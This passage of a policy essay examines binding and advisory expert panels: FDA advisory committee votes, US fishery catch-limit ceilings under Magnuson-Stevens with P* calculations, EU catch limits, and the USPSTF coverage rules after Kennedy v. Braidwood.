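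One year after the vote, the FDA had followed positive and negative panel votes at similar rates, approving 127 of the 149 drugs with a positive vote (85%) and declining to approve 58 of the 66 with a negative one (88%). By November 2022, it had approved 142 of 147 drugs with positive votes (97%) but also 20 of 60 with negative votes, so its decisions matched only 67% of the negative votes.

The length of follow-up explains an apparent contradiction between two studies. Zhang and colleagues found that when the FDA disagreed with a panel, the FDA was stricter 75% of the time, while Daval and colleagues found that it was more often more lenient. After one year, 22 of the 30 disagreements in the Daval data, or 73%, were cases where the FDA held back a drug that the panel favored, which is close to Zhang's figure. By 2022, 20 of the 25 remaining disagreements were approvals against the panel's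 advice.

Most of those late approvals probably did not defy the panel. The median time from vote to approval was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one, and companies can collect new evidence in 700 days. However, the FDA rarely asked the panel to review the new evidence. It held second votes on eight drugs. The panel switched from no to yes on six of them, and the FDA approved all eight.

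Some FDA approvals openly went against the panel's advice. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* lists ten approved drugs that had received a negative vote, among 114 approved drugs that had gone to a panel first. The best known is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment that the FDA approved in 2021 after its panel had voted almost unanimously against it. The backlash damaged the agency's reputation, which is roughly the consequence one would expect when the law does not require the agency to defer to its panels.

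The evidence on close votes is thinner. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA departed more often from less united panels, which is sensible if a narrow margin carries little information. Five votes in the Daval sample were tied, and the FDA approved four of those drugs. It never approved volanesorsen, which a panel had backed by 12 to 8. Zhang and colleagues found no link between disagreement and members' conflicts of interest, public testimony or press coverage. The panels could still be biased, because a conflict that pushed the panel and the agency in the same direction would not show up as disagreement. Millman (2026), in *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees*, reports research showing that members who represent patients and consumers often have ties to groups that drug companies fund.

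High agreement between panel votes and FDA decisions doesn't show that the votes influence the agency. Daval and colleagues mention two other possibilities: panels may be good at predicting what the agency already intends, or the agency may arrange the panel to get the answer it wants. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) bears on the second. Half of the 1,315 votes came from temporary members whom the FDA added for a particular meeting. In 18 of the 88 meetings, the FDA's action matched the majority of one group but not the other, and in 12 of those 18 it sided with the temporary members. That may be because they knew more about the disease. But in about a fifth of meetings, the choice of temporary members could have changed the result.

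### The FDA's recent votes

The FDA has asked for fewer votes. It held 50 drug panel meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and the share of new drugs that went to a panel before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, cut the meetings further after arriving in spring 2025. According to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*, the agency then went nine months without a panel meeting, until 1 May 2026. Prasad and Makary left around that time, and their temporary successors scheduled several more meetings.

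On consecutive days in July 2026, the FDA's cell and gene therapy panel voted 9 to 3 against Capricor's treatment for a muscle-wasting disease and 10 to 3 for Replimune's treatment for advanced skin cancer, according to BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust*. FDA reviewers had called Replimune's main trial "not interpretable", and the agency had rejected the drug twice. BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA's return to reliability* reported that the FDA approved Replimune's drug in August, while Capricor faced a possible delay as the agency discussed further data with the company.

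The Replimune vote is weaker evidence that a panel can move the agency than it looks, because new leaders had taken over since the last rejection and had been reversing their predecessors' decisions in other cases. The panel had only four standing members shortly before the meetings, so most of the 12 or 13 people who voted each day were probably temporary. In September the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new members. The acting commissioner who announced it has since been replaced by another, Sara Brenner, whose appointment Gardner (2026) reported on 1 December in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*.

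A close vote can be useful to an agency even when it is weak evidence about the science. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reported that narrow majorities of another panel, also in July, recommended letting pharmacies make up four peptides for individual patients. The FDA had barred the peptides three years earlier on safety grounds, and nobody had rigorously tested them for the proposed uses. If each member is right 60% of the time, a one-vote majority is 60% likely to be right. An agency that wants to lift the ban can still announce that its experts recommended doing so.

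### From yes-or-no votes to numbers

The FDA's record is an imperfect guide to numerical thresholds, because a drug panel chooses between two answers and an air-quality or catch-limit panel chooses among many. There may be no majority for any single number. If seven members' preferred soot limits are 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11 and 11 µg/m³, all seven will agree that 12 is too high, five will support a limit of 10 or lower, four will support 9 or lower, and two will support 8. The regulator can therefore get a unanimous vote or a 4 to 3 split from the same panel, depending on which question it asks. In 2022, CASAC's members similarly all opposed 12 but disagreed on what should replace it.

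Wording affects even plain yes-or-no votes. Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, read the explanations that members of the FDA's cancer drug panel gave for 990 votes between 2008 and 2022. Members described 9.3% of the votes as difficult. The share was about 4% when the question was simply whether to approve the drug, and roughly 15 percentage points higher when it was whether to withdraw an approved use. One member thought a drug should be approved but disliked having to say whether its benefits outweighed its risks, although the two questions sound nearly the same.

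Greenberg and colleagues concluded that difficulty alone was no reason to abandon yes-or-no voting. That seems fair for a decision about one drug. But a vote hides how sure each member is, and one member of the cancer panel said of a vote that "it was 51-49 in my head". This lost information matters more when the regulator has to choose a number, because a member who barely prefers 9 to 10 and one who thinks 10 would be a disaster cast the same vote.

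A panel could instead ask each member for a number and publish all of them. If each member likes a limit less the further it is from their own preferred number, the median, which is 9 in the example above, would beat or tie with every other value in a head-to-head vote. The median is also hard to manipulate. A member who prefers 8 gains nothing by demanding 2, whereas doing so would lower an average by almost a microgram. But a median of recommended limits still reflects each member's tolerance for risk as well as their view of the evidence. To give the regulator only the facts, the members would have to estimate the harm at each level without recommending a limit.

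## US fishing limits: advice as a legal ceiling

American fisheries law nearly separates the facts from the choice of limit. Scientists estimate how much fish a fleet can take from a stock (a population managed as one unit) without overfishing. A council decides how much risk of overfishing to accept. The estimate and the accepted risk together produce a number that the council's catch limit may not exceed.

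Eight regional councils manage fisheries in federal waters under the *Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act* (1976). Their voting members are state fisheries officials, a regional director of the federal fisheries service (NOAA Fisheries), and people the Secretary of Commerce picks from governors' lists. The Secretary must try to balance active commercial and recreational fishers among these appointees, so many members have a livelihood or a hobby at stake. Each council also appoints a scientific and statistical committee.

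Before 2006 a fishery council could set a catch limit higher than its scientists advised, as long as it could argue that it had used the best available science. That year Congress required every council to set annual catch limits that "may not exceed the fishing level recommendations" of its scientific committee or of a peer review process. Councils had until 2010 to set these limits for stocks then being overfished, and until 2011 for the rest.

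The same section of the Act still calls the committees' recommendations "advisory in nature". The two provisions are compatible if the ceiling rule is an exception that applies only to catch limits. A council may reject its scientists' advice on closed areas or types of net, and may set a catch limit as far below their figure as it chooses.

A court has enforced the ceiling strictly. In 2013 the fisheries service let New England boats carry over part of their uncaught quota from the year before, so the total permitted catch could exceed the scientists' figure for some stocks. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Pritzker* (2014), a federal judge in Washington held that this broke the Act. The service's reasons for helping the fleet did not matter, whereas in an air-quality case the parties argue mostly about whether the regulator's reasons are adequate.

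The Act's wording is ambiguous because it does not define "fishing level recommendations" and mentions a peer review process as an alternative to the committee. Under the federal guidelines, the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Standards*, the relevant recommendation is the acceptable biological catch, which only the scientific committee may recommend, and peer review does not replace the committee. But the Act denies these guidelines the force of law. Since *Loper Bright*, a dispute about fishing boats under this Act, a judge would decide independently what "fishing level recommendations" means.

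### From the overfishing limit to the catch target

A council's catch limit comes out of a chain of numbers, each of which may be no higher than the one before:

| Number | Who sets it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Overfishing limit | Scientists, from an assessment of the stock | Estimates the catch at the highest fishing rate the stock can sustain |
| Acceptable biological catch | The scientific committee, using a formula the council adopted | Allows for errors in the estimate above |
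| Annual catch limit | The council | Caps the year's catch, and may allow for economic or ecological concerns |
| Annual catch target (optional) | The council | Leaves room for late or inaccurate catch reports |

Under the ceiling rule, the annual catch limit (third row) can't exceed the acceptable biological catch (second row). The guidelines allow both to equal the overfishing limit (first row), but if a council proposes that without a good justification, the Secretary may presume that the plan won't prevent overfishing.

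For tilefish off the Mid-Atlantic coast, the sequence of limits includes an additional step, a cap on landings (Federal Register, 2026). In September 2026, the Western Pacific council's scientists met to consider an acceptable biological catch for bottomfish in American Samoa, a week before the council was due to meet. The council could then set its limit below the scientists' figure (Samoa News, *Western Pacific scientists to review fishing rules and bottomfish catch*, 2026).

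Some fish fall outside the ceiling. The requirement for annual limits exempts most species that live about a year, as well as stocks that countries manage together under an international agreement. The Secretary manages tuna, swordfish and sharks that cross several Atlantic councils' waters, but has no scientific committee of this kind.

### Choosing the risk and computing the number

A control rule is the formula that turns an overfishing limit into an acceptable biological catch. One common type is called P* ("P-star"), where P* is the chance of overfishing that the council will accept.

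Scientists do not know the true overfishing limit, so they describe it with a probability distribution, often a lognormal one. This means that the logarithm of the true limit follows a bell curve, and the estimate is as likely to be double the truth as half of it. If the median estimate is *M* and the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ, the chance that a catch *C* exceeds the true limit is

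P(overfishing) = Φ((ln *C* − ln *M*) / σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Setting this chance equal to P* and solving for the catch gives

*C* = *M* × exp(σ × *z*),

where *z* is the point on the curve with a share P* below it.

Suppose the median estimate is 1,000 tonnes, σ is 0.36 and the council accepts a 40% chance of overfishing. For 40%, *z* is −0.253. Multiplying by 0.36 gives −0.091, and exp(−0.091) is 0.913, so the ceiling is about 913 tonnes. If the scientists know the stock less well and σ is 1.0, the ceiling falls to about 776 tonnes.

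| Accepted chance of overfishing | Ceiling in tonnes, σ = 0.36 | Ceiling in tonnes, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 45% | 956 | 882 |
| 40% | 913 | 776 |
| 30% | 828 | 592 |
| 20% | 739 | 431 |

A σ of 0.36 is realistic for a well-studied stock. Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011) estimated it by comparing successive assessments of the same Pacific stocks and measuring how far the estimates moved. At that value, the true limit has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying between 700 and 1,430 tonnes. With a σ of 1.0, the range widens to about 370 to 2,700 tonnes.

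There is a limit to how much risk a council can accept. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Daley* (2000), the D.C. Circuit rejected a summer flounder quota that had at most an 18% chance of keeping fishing to its target, and said the chance had to be at least 50%. The guidelines set the same minimum for the chance of avoiding overfishing. A 40% chance of overfishing is therefore within the limit. Overfishing here means taking too many fish in one year, and a stock can usually recover from that if the next assessment corrects the error.

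P* measures the chance that a catch ceiling is too high, but not by how much. Both of the 40% ceilings above carry the same chance of overfishing. For the well-known stock, there is a one-in-five chance that the true limit is below 739 tonnes, which would make a catch of 913 tonnes at least 24% too high. For the poorly known stock, there is the same chance that the true limit is below 431 tonnes, which would make a catch of 776 tonnes at least 80% too high. To limit the size of its mistakes, a council would have to accept a lower P* for stocks it knows less about.

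Jeffrey proposed a similar division of labour, in which scientists report probabilities and someone else chooses how much error to tolerate. A council may openly weigh jobs and the fishing economy when it chooses P*, so scientists have less reason to build caution into the science, and the council has less reason to attack the science when it wants a higher catch. By raising P* from 40% to 45%, the council can add 43 tonnes to the ceiling for the well-known stock without anyone disputing the assessment.

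The scientists keep some judgement, because for most stocks there isn't enough data to calculate σ and someone has to choose it. The committee may also recommend a figure that differs from the result of the council's control rule, for example because few young fish are surviving, but it must explain why.

### When the scientists disagree

A council receives a single number from its scientists, even if they disagreed over it. Under the guidelines, a committee should try to resolve conflicting science so that the council does not have to debate technical matters. When the committee acts as a peer reviewer, it should aim for consensus and record minority views if it cannot reach one. If it rejects an outside peer review, it must publish a report explaining where and why it disagrees.

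The Act requires councils to decide by majority vote but sets no voting rule for their scientific committees. The way a committee settles disputes can therefore greatly change the catch ceiling. For example, half the members might trust a model that estimates the overfishing limit at 800 tonnes, while the other half trust one that estimates it at 1,250. If both models have a σ of 0.36 and P* is 40%, the first gives a ceiling of 730 tonnes and the second gives 1,141. If the committee treats the models as equally likely and combines them, the ceiling is about 895 tonnes.

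One vote could therefore move the legal ceiling by 411 tonnes, and the council could not choose the higher figure by citing the experts who supported it. Combining the models seems the better way to handle an even split because it counts the disagreement as part of the uncertainty. It also sets the ceiling slightly below the 913 tonnes that a single model centred on 1,000 would give. Disagreement among the experts can therefore slightly reduce the council's freedom, whereas in the soot reviews it gave the Administrator more.

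A single ceiling leaves dissenting scientists with less recourse, however. Minority members of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee could hope that an Administrator would side with them, as Regan did on the daily limit. A fisheries council cannot side with a scientist who thinks the committee's figure is too low, because it may not exceed that figure. A scientist who thinks the figure is too high can only try to persuade the council to set a lower limit.

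### Councils that appoint their own scientists

One objection to the ceiling rule is that each council appoints the scientists whose advice binds it, so a council that dislikes a number could appoint people more likely to produce a different one. Challengers could not use the Federal Advisory Committee Act, as the paediatricians did against Kennedy's vaccine appointees, because Congress exempted the councils and their committees from it. Under the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the Secretary needs cause to remove a council member whom the Secretary appointed, but the scientists have no similar protection.

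Some safeguards protect the committee's independence. Members must have strong scientific credentials and be government employees, academics or independent experts. They must disclose any financial interests in fishing, and they generally meet in public. Many work for state or federal agencies, so the council does not control their main job. Most councils also have more than a dozen voting members and decide by majority, which makes a sudden purge harder than it was at the EPA, where one official could dismiss everybody by email. The arrangement seems fair for fishing advice, but the members are less independent than the word "ceiling" suggests. People have more reason to fight over appointments when a panel's advice is more binding, and in preventive care that fight became a constitutional dispute.

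Councils can also press the scientists they already have. In *The impact of empowering scientific advisory committees to constrain catch limits in US fisheries* (*Science and Public Policy*, 2013), Scott Crosson, a federal fisheries economist, studied the first years of the new system and found councils sending recommendations back to their committees for reconsideration. That is sometimes proper, since a committee can make mistakes, as CASAC did over the aspen study. But a council that may send a number back as often as it likes can wear its scientists down, so the rules on when a committee may reopen a number are important. Crosson's study covers those rules and the turnover of committee members.

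Crosson also reported cuts of 25 to 50% for stocks that had no assessment. A P* calculation requires an estimated overfishing limit, so scientists use a rule of thumb for these stocks instead. The size of the cut is largely a choice about caution, which means the facts can't be neatly separated from judgments about risk. The ceiling is still legally binding even though it rests on the weakest evidence, so fishers who land mostly unassessed species have the best grounds for complaint.

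### Stocks before and after 2006

Crosson compared the number of overfished stocks before and after the change, using the government's index of 230 important stocks. Federal reports now allow a longer comparison, although they cover more stocks than that index. NOAA Fisheries' *Fishery Stock Status Updates* defines a stock as subject to "overfishing" when its annual rate of catch is too high, and as "overfished" when its population is too small.

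| | End of 2007 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject to overfishing | 41 of 244 stocks with known status (17%) | 23 of 372 (6%) |
| Overfished | 45 of 190 stocks with known status (24%) | 42 of 263 (16%) |

The later figures come from NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024*, and the earlier ones from the agency's equivalent report for 2007. Part of the improvement reflects the larger number of stocks that scientists have assessed. If every stock added since 2007 were healthy, leaving them out would raise the 2024 shares to 9% for overfishing and 22% for overfished stocks. Even on that pessimistic assumption, overfishing fell by almost half, while the share of overfished stocks barely changed. This is roughly what we would expect if catch limits work, since a council can cut the catch within a year but a depleted population may need decades to regrow. Warming water and damaged habitat can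 also limit its recovery.

The fall in overfishing cannot be attributed to the ceiling rule alone, because the 2006 law also required catch limits for nearly every managed stock and measures to correct overruns. Nobody can tell from national counts how councils would have acted if catch limits had been compulsory but scientific advice had not been binding.

A ceiling on catch limits does not always prevent overfishing. About 9% of stocks exceeded their catch limits in 2024. Blueline tilefish off the southern Atlantic coast joined the overfishing list because boats caught too much, while golden tilefish off the Mid-Atlantic joined it because a new assessment found that the harvest rate was too high. A council that follows its scientists' number can still allow overfishing if that number is too high, a risk that P* allows for.

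### Changes since 2025

The ceiling rule is still law, and the guidelines in force in August 2026 repeat it. But in April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on making American seafood more competitive, and the fisheries service has been pressing councils to loosen other restrictions. In the summer of 2026 it wrote to all eight councils and its own division for migratory species, asking them to reassess their plans and consider removing species that no longer need federal management, as Mother Jones' *Trump Administration's New Priorities Put Profits Ahead of Marine Conservation* (2026) reported. The service did not specify in the letters what scientific findings would decide which species to remove.

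The ceiling applies only to stocks that a council manages. Once a council removes a stock from its plan, the stock has no annual catch limit for scientific advice to cap. The guidelines discourage careless removals by calling for a thorough analysis of ten factors, and they treat a stock caught mainly in federal waters as needing management if it is overfished or likely to become so, but they lack the force of law.

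Eugenio Piñeiro Soler, who heads NOAA Fisheries, argued in the agency's *Advancing Agency-Level Reforms to Restore American Seafood Competitiveness* (2026) that fishers need the government to remove bureaucratic barriers. In *Administration Commercial Fishing Industry Wins*, the agency also says it has raised catch limits based on the best available science. But Sturgeon (2026) reported in *NOAA Fisheries Takes A ‘Sharp Turn Away From Science’* that the agency's focus on commercial interests threatens that science.

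Late enforcement can weaken a limit even when the limit itself stays the same. Ocean Conservancy's *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025) described a fishery that the agency failed to close on time in 2025, which let boats keep fishing a long-depleted stock at an unsustainable rate for nearly a month. The group campaigns for stricter protection, and a single lapse does not establish a trend.

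Under P*, research cuts could lower the catch ceiling, because fewer surveys would leave scientists knowing less about each stock and the committee might raise σ accordingly. In the example above, raising σ from 0.36 to 1.0 lowers the ceiling by 137 tonnes. An administration that wants bigger catches therefore has a reason to pay for surveys, as long as the scientific committees are free to report how uncertain they are.

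### Catch limits in the European Union

EU ministers have no such ceiling when they set catch limits. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body with 20 member countries, publishes advice on how much fish boats should take from each stock in the north-east Atlantic. The European Commission proposes limits, and national fisheries ministers adopt them. Under EU law, fisheries measures should follow the best available scientific advice, but the ministers may set a limit above ICES's figure.

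*Landing the Blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) compared limits with advice from 2001 to 2015 and found that ministers set roughly seven in ten limits above the advice. The average excess was about 20%, and it shrank over the period. *Fisheries Mismanagement* (O'Leary, Smart and colleagues, 2011), which covered decisions going back to 1987, put the share at 68%. The two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent, but anyone can check the limits and the advice, which are both public.

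In 2013 the EU tightened its law to require that fishing be reduced to the rate that gives the largest sustainable catch, by 2015 where possible and by 2020 at the latest for all stocks. For 2020 ICES advised zero catch for several depleted stocks, including cod in the Celtic Sea and whiting in the Irish Sea. Ministers allowed some catch anyway. An environmental group, Friends of the Irish Environment, challenged the limits in the Irish courts, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

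The ministers faced a practical problem because cod and whiting swim among healthier fish and EU rules require boats to land and count what they catch. With a limit of zero, the first cod caught could close a whole mixed fishery. An Advocate General, who gives the court an independent opinion before it rules, thought the 2020 deadline was absolute and the limits unlawful.

In case C-330/22, decided in January 2024, the court disagreed and upheld the limits. It held that the deadline binds ministers for the stocks that boats set out to catch. For stocks caught only incidentally, the regional plan for western waters left ministers some discretion, which they had not clearly exceeded. ICES's zero-catch advice therefore did not bind them. The target that the legislature wrote into law is what constrains ministers.

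Under the American ceiling rule, the answer would probably have been different. If a scientific committee recommends an acceptable biological catch of zero, the council's limit must also be zero, and that provision makes no exception for incidental catches. The guidelines soften this slightly by not requiring further measures after a fishery is closed if boats still catch small amounts by accident and this is unlikely to cause overfishing.

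Seven in ten European limits exceed scientific advice, against almost none in the United States. This difference shows that American councils obey the ceiling, which judges enforce by striking down limits that exceed it. It is much weaker evidence that binding advice protects fish stocks. An American committee's number already includes the council's own tolerance for risk, whereas ICES usually computes its headline figure from a standard approach that ministers do not adjust stock by stock. Some of the extra risk that European ministers accept by exceeding the advice is risk an American council would accept one step earlier, by choosing a P* (the accepted probability of overfishing) of 45% over 40%.

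The areas for which Europe sets catch limits often differ from the areas ICES assesses, so measuring how far the limits exceed the advice takes some guesswork. Europe also shares many stocks with Norway and, since Brexit, with Britain, so ministers who set cautious limits alone might leave more fish for their neighbours. Most American councils manage stocks that foreign fleets may not fish without permission. Scientists may also give different advice when they know that their number will become law. A fair test would need the same stocks under both systems, or at least the same measure of fishing pressure before and after a government made its advice binding. The American record comes closest to that, but Congress introduced compulsory catch limits in the same law, which makes the effect of binding advice hard to isolate.

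## US preventive care: recommendations that insurers must follow

The advice of the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) binds private companies, unlike the scientists' number in American fisheries, which binds a public council. The task force's 16 unpaid members review screening tests, counselling and preventive medicines and grade each one. Most private health plans must cover anything graded A or B at no charge to the patient.

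The US Preventive Services Task Force was created in 1984 and only gave advice until the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Rather than listing the services that insurers must cover for free, the Act requires them to cover any service that has "in effect" an A or B rating from the task force. No official has to adopt a recommendation before this duty arises. The Health Secretary must leave at least a year between a new recommendation and the date when insurers have to comply.

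More than 40 services now have one of the top two grades, including breast cancer screening, diabetes tests and nicotine patches. More than 150 million people with private insurance rely on the rule, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Pink ribbons won’t keep mammograms free. Here's what will* (2026). It also reports that fewer women had mammograms when some Medicare plans began charging for them in the early 2000s.

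### From evidence to a grade

Members make two judgements about each service: how large its net benefit is once they subtract the harms, and how certain they are. The grade follows from a grid in the USPSTF procedure manual:

| Certainty | Substantial benefit | Moderate benefit | Small benefit | No benefit, or net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

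An I grade means that the evidence is insufficient. For insurers, only the line between moderate and small benefit usually matters, since A and B have the same legal effect and C has none. The grade definitions describe that line only in words. Deciding how much benefit counts as moderate is partly a value judgement, like deciding which effects of ozone are adverse. A fishery council chooses how much risk to accept and leaves the estimates to its scientists, but the task force both estimates the benefit and decides whether it is large enough.

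The statute mentions cost-effectiveness, but the US Preventive Services Task Force has long kept cost out of its grades because an A or B triggers coverage, as AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) explains. Others pay for that coverage, and nobody in the process has to weigh the expense.

### A risk of 10%

A grade can depend on a number, which then works as a regulatory threshold. The USPSTF's *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2022) grades statins, which lower cholesterol, for people aged 40 to 75 who have at least one risk factor, such as smoking or high blood pressure. Statins get a B if a patient's estimated chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years is 10% or more. If it is between 7.5% and just under 10%, they get a C, so the insurer may charge.

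Insurers' duty to pay for statins begins at a 10% risk of a cardiovascular event over ten years, but the benefit rises gradually with risk. In the pooled trials, statins cut cardiovascular events by 28%. If that reduction is the same at every level of risk and lasts ten years (the trials ran for 3.3 years on average), statins would prevent 2.8 events among 100 people with a 10% risk, about 2.8 among 100 people at 9.9%, and 2.1 among 100 people at 7.5%.

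The risk estimates are also rough. Doctors can use a formula from two American heart associations, but many studies have found that it predicts too many events. If it overstates risk by a fifth, a patient whose true risk is 8.3% will score 10% and qualify. Some evidence suggests that it understates risk in disadvantaged communities, where patients who ought to qualify may not. Better equations could change whether many people qualify without a vote by the task force.

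A recommendation's grade can depend on age as well as risk. Screening for colorectal cancer gets a B from 45 to 49, an A from 50 to 75 and a C after that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force*. Insurers' duty to cover routine screening therefore ends when the patient turns 76.

### Eleven votes out of sixteen

A recommendation passes only if two thirds of the current members vote for it, which means 11 when all 16 seats are full. The USPSTF's *Procedure Manual Section 1* prohibits secret ballots but also minority reports. The minutes record the result without the count, so insurers cannot tell from them whether a grade passed unanimously or by 11 to 5.

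Requiring a large majority makes sense for a panel whose vote has legal effect. If each member is independently right 60% of the time, an 11 to 5 majority is 92% likely to be right, compared with 69% for a 9 to 7 majority. A panel split 10 to 6 also can't widen anyone's options here, because that vote produces no new grade. The silence about dissent is harder to defend, because a Health Secretary reviewing a recommendation, or a doctor applying it, would surely want to know what the five dissenting members objected to.

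Members with a conflict of interest do not vote, but the two-thirds requirement applies to the whole current membership, so read literally, a recusal has the same effect as a no vote. If five of 16 members step aside, the other 11 must all vote yes. Vacant seats reduce the number of votes needed, so six would be enough on a panel with only eight members.

### Why binding advice needs a boss

Braidwood Management, a wellness business with about 70 employees, did not want to pay for some of these services. It sued with other small businesses and individuals, relying on the Appointments Clause of the US Constitution, which governs how officials with significant federal power get their jobs. The President must nominate "principal officers" and the Senate must confirm them, but Congress may let a department head appoint "inferior officers", whose work a principal officer directs and supervises.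 The clause does not cover people who only advise, so the members became officers only because of the trigger rule.

Until 2023, the director of a small agency within the Health Department appointed the members of the Preventive Services Task Force. The Appointments Clause does not let such a director appoint either principal or inferior officers. The government first argued that the members were employees rather than officers. On that view, according to The Regulatory Review's *Expert Officers Under Political Supervision* (2025), Congress had made their ratings binding much as regulations adopt technical standards written by private organisations. The trial judge disagreed, and the government dropped the argument on appeal. The Health Secretary then reappointed the members personally.

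The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the task force's members had no superior. The Affordable Care Act requires the task force to be "independent" and, as far as practicable, free of political pressure, and the judges could not see how a politician could supervise such a body.

In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025) the Supreme Court reversed by 6 to 3 and upheld the appointments. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on the Secretary's powers to dismiss task force members at will and to review their recommendations. During the year before a recommendation binds insurers, the Secretary can ask the task force to withdraw it, replace the members who refuse, and ask again. The Secretary can also direct that a recommendation not be "in effect", or issue a regulation requiring approval before any recommendation takes effect. Vaccine recommendations already work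 that way, binding insurers only after the director of the CDC adopts them.

The majority read "independent" to mean independent of the universities, hospitals and professional bodies that members come from. It said that even a broader reading would protect members only while they formulate a recommendation. It doubted that the Secretary could order the task force to give an A or B grade, but noted that the Secretary might get the same result by replacing unwilling members.

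Justice Thomas, dissenting with Justices Alito and Gorsuch, thought that Congress had never given the Secretary power to appoint the members. The majority had found that power by combining the 1999 statute, which lets the agency's director "convene" the task force, with a 1966 reorganisation plan that moved the functions of such officials to the Secretary. Thomas thought Congress wanted an expert body that answered directly to the President, and that the one-year interval let the Secretary decide when insurers must comply but not whether. The dissent is probably closer to what Congress meant by "independent", though it would have required Senate confirmation for 16 part-time volunteers. It still left the President free to dismiss them, and none of the nine justices thought that people whose advice has legal force could be unaccountable.

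US federal law therefore limits how independent a panel can be if its advice is binding. A purely advisory panel can fall outside the Appointments Clause, but once its recommendations have legal effect, its members need either a politically accountable superior or nomination by the President and consent from the Senate. The parties had agreed that the members were officers, so the Court did not rule on the government's original theory that a statute can give legal effect to outsiders' advice without making them officials.

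Congress could probably protect task force members from dismissal without cause if it left the Secretary an express power to overrule them. In 2021 the Court treated patent judges, who had the same protection, as inferior officers because a superior could review their decisions. Congress could also require the Secretary to publish reasons for overruling the task force, whose recommendations would stand if the Secretary did nothing. The statutory passages that the Court quoted do not require such reasons.

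### The same objection to fishery councils

Two commercial fishermen had already used the Appointments Clause against the council that manages fisheries from New York to Virginia. In 2022 the council voted to lower commercial catches of scup, summer flounder and black sea bass, and the Commerce Secretary approved the change. The fishermen argued that the council's members were improperly appointed officers.

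The fishermen won their legal argument in the Third Circuit's *Lofstad v. Raimondo* (2024), but the lower catch limits stayed in place. The court held that most of the council's work, including proposing catch limits, was only advice, since the Secretary could reject a plan for any reason. But the Act also let a council block the Secretary from limiting who may enter a fishery, handing management to certain states, or repealing a plan. Nobody could override those vetoes, so the court held that members were principal officers and their appointments were invalid. The judges removed the three vetoes and left the council as an adviser. They kept the lower limits because those had not depended on a veto. Judge Rendell dissented, doubting that the vetoes amounted to significant authority when only the Secretary could issue regulations.

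The two courts cured the same defect differently: the Supreme Court left the task force's recommendations binding and stressed the Secretary's control, while the Third Circuit removed the fishery councils' vetoes. The government had told the Third Circuit that councils rarely used the vetoes, and in February 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) told Congress that it would not appeal. Two lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represented the fishermen, call the councils unaccountable makers of federal policy. The foundation also represents another challenger in a similar suit, *Bell v. Raimondo* (Scacchi and Poon, 2025).

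The reasoning in *Lofstad* might extend to the ceiling that scientific committees place on catch limits, although the fishermen did not challenge it. The council cannot set a limit above a committee's figure, and in 2014 a judge held the federal fisheries service to the figure as well. The council, not the Commerce Secretary, appoints the scientists. A challenger could therefore call the figure a veto that no accountable official can override. The government could reply that the scientists supply one input to a limit that the Secretary issues, or that the ceiling does not apply to plans the Secretary writes. *Braidwood* helps the challenger somewhat, since the task force survived only because the health secretary had a degree of control over it that the Commerce Secretary does not obviously have over these scientists.

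### The task force since the ruling

After the ruling, Health Secretary Kennedy kept the task force from meeting for well over a year. His department cancelled the July 2025 meeting, a government shutdown prevented the November one, and the department postponed those planned for March and July 2026. Existing grades stayed in force, so patients kept their free services, but the task force could not update the list.

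In May 2026 Kennedy dismissed the Task Force's chair, John Wong, and vice chair, Esa Davis, before their terms ended (Associated Press, 2026, *RFK Jr. fires leaders of group that sets guidelines*). In his letters, he praised their work and said the step would avoid "uncertainty that could jeopardize the validity of future Task Force actions", but did not say what the uncertainty was (Luhby, 2026, *RFK Jr. terminates heads of preventive services task force amid overhaul*). Half the seats were then empty. Kennedy had called the panel "lackadaisical and negligent" and promised more frequent meetings (Becker's Hospital Review, *RFK Jr. ousts 2 preventive services task force leads*).

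Wong and a former chair, Michael Silverstein, said the administration had also blocked a finished recommendation that endorsed self-testing for cervical cancer as an alternative to Pap smears (HealthDay's *RFK Jr. Fires Two Leaders of Major U.S. Health Task Force* (2026)). Kavanaugh had described the Secretary reviewing recommendations after the task force issues them. An administration can stop the advice earlier by withholding publication, and then no official has to overrule a new grade in public.

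Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026) reports that Kennedy appointed eight members to the task force on 17 September. Staggered four-year terms would open roughly that many seats in under two years anyway. Critics objected more to the selection. Seventeen senators complained that the department had cut the nomination period from about a year to a month, and doctors worried that it had chosen specialists over experts in prevention and general medicine, as Stein (2026) reported in *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members on federal task force*. Specialists mostly treat people already ill or at high risk, whereas the task force has to judge whether a test does more good than harm among people who feel well.

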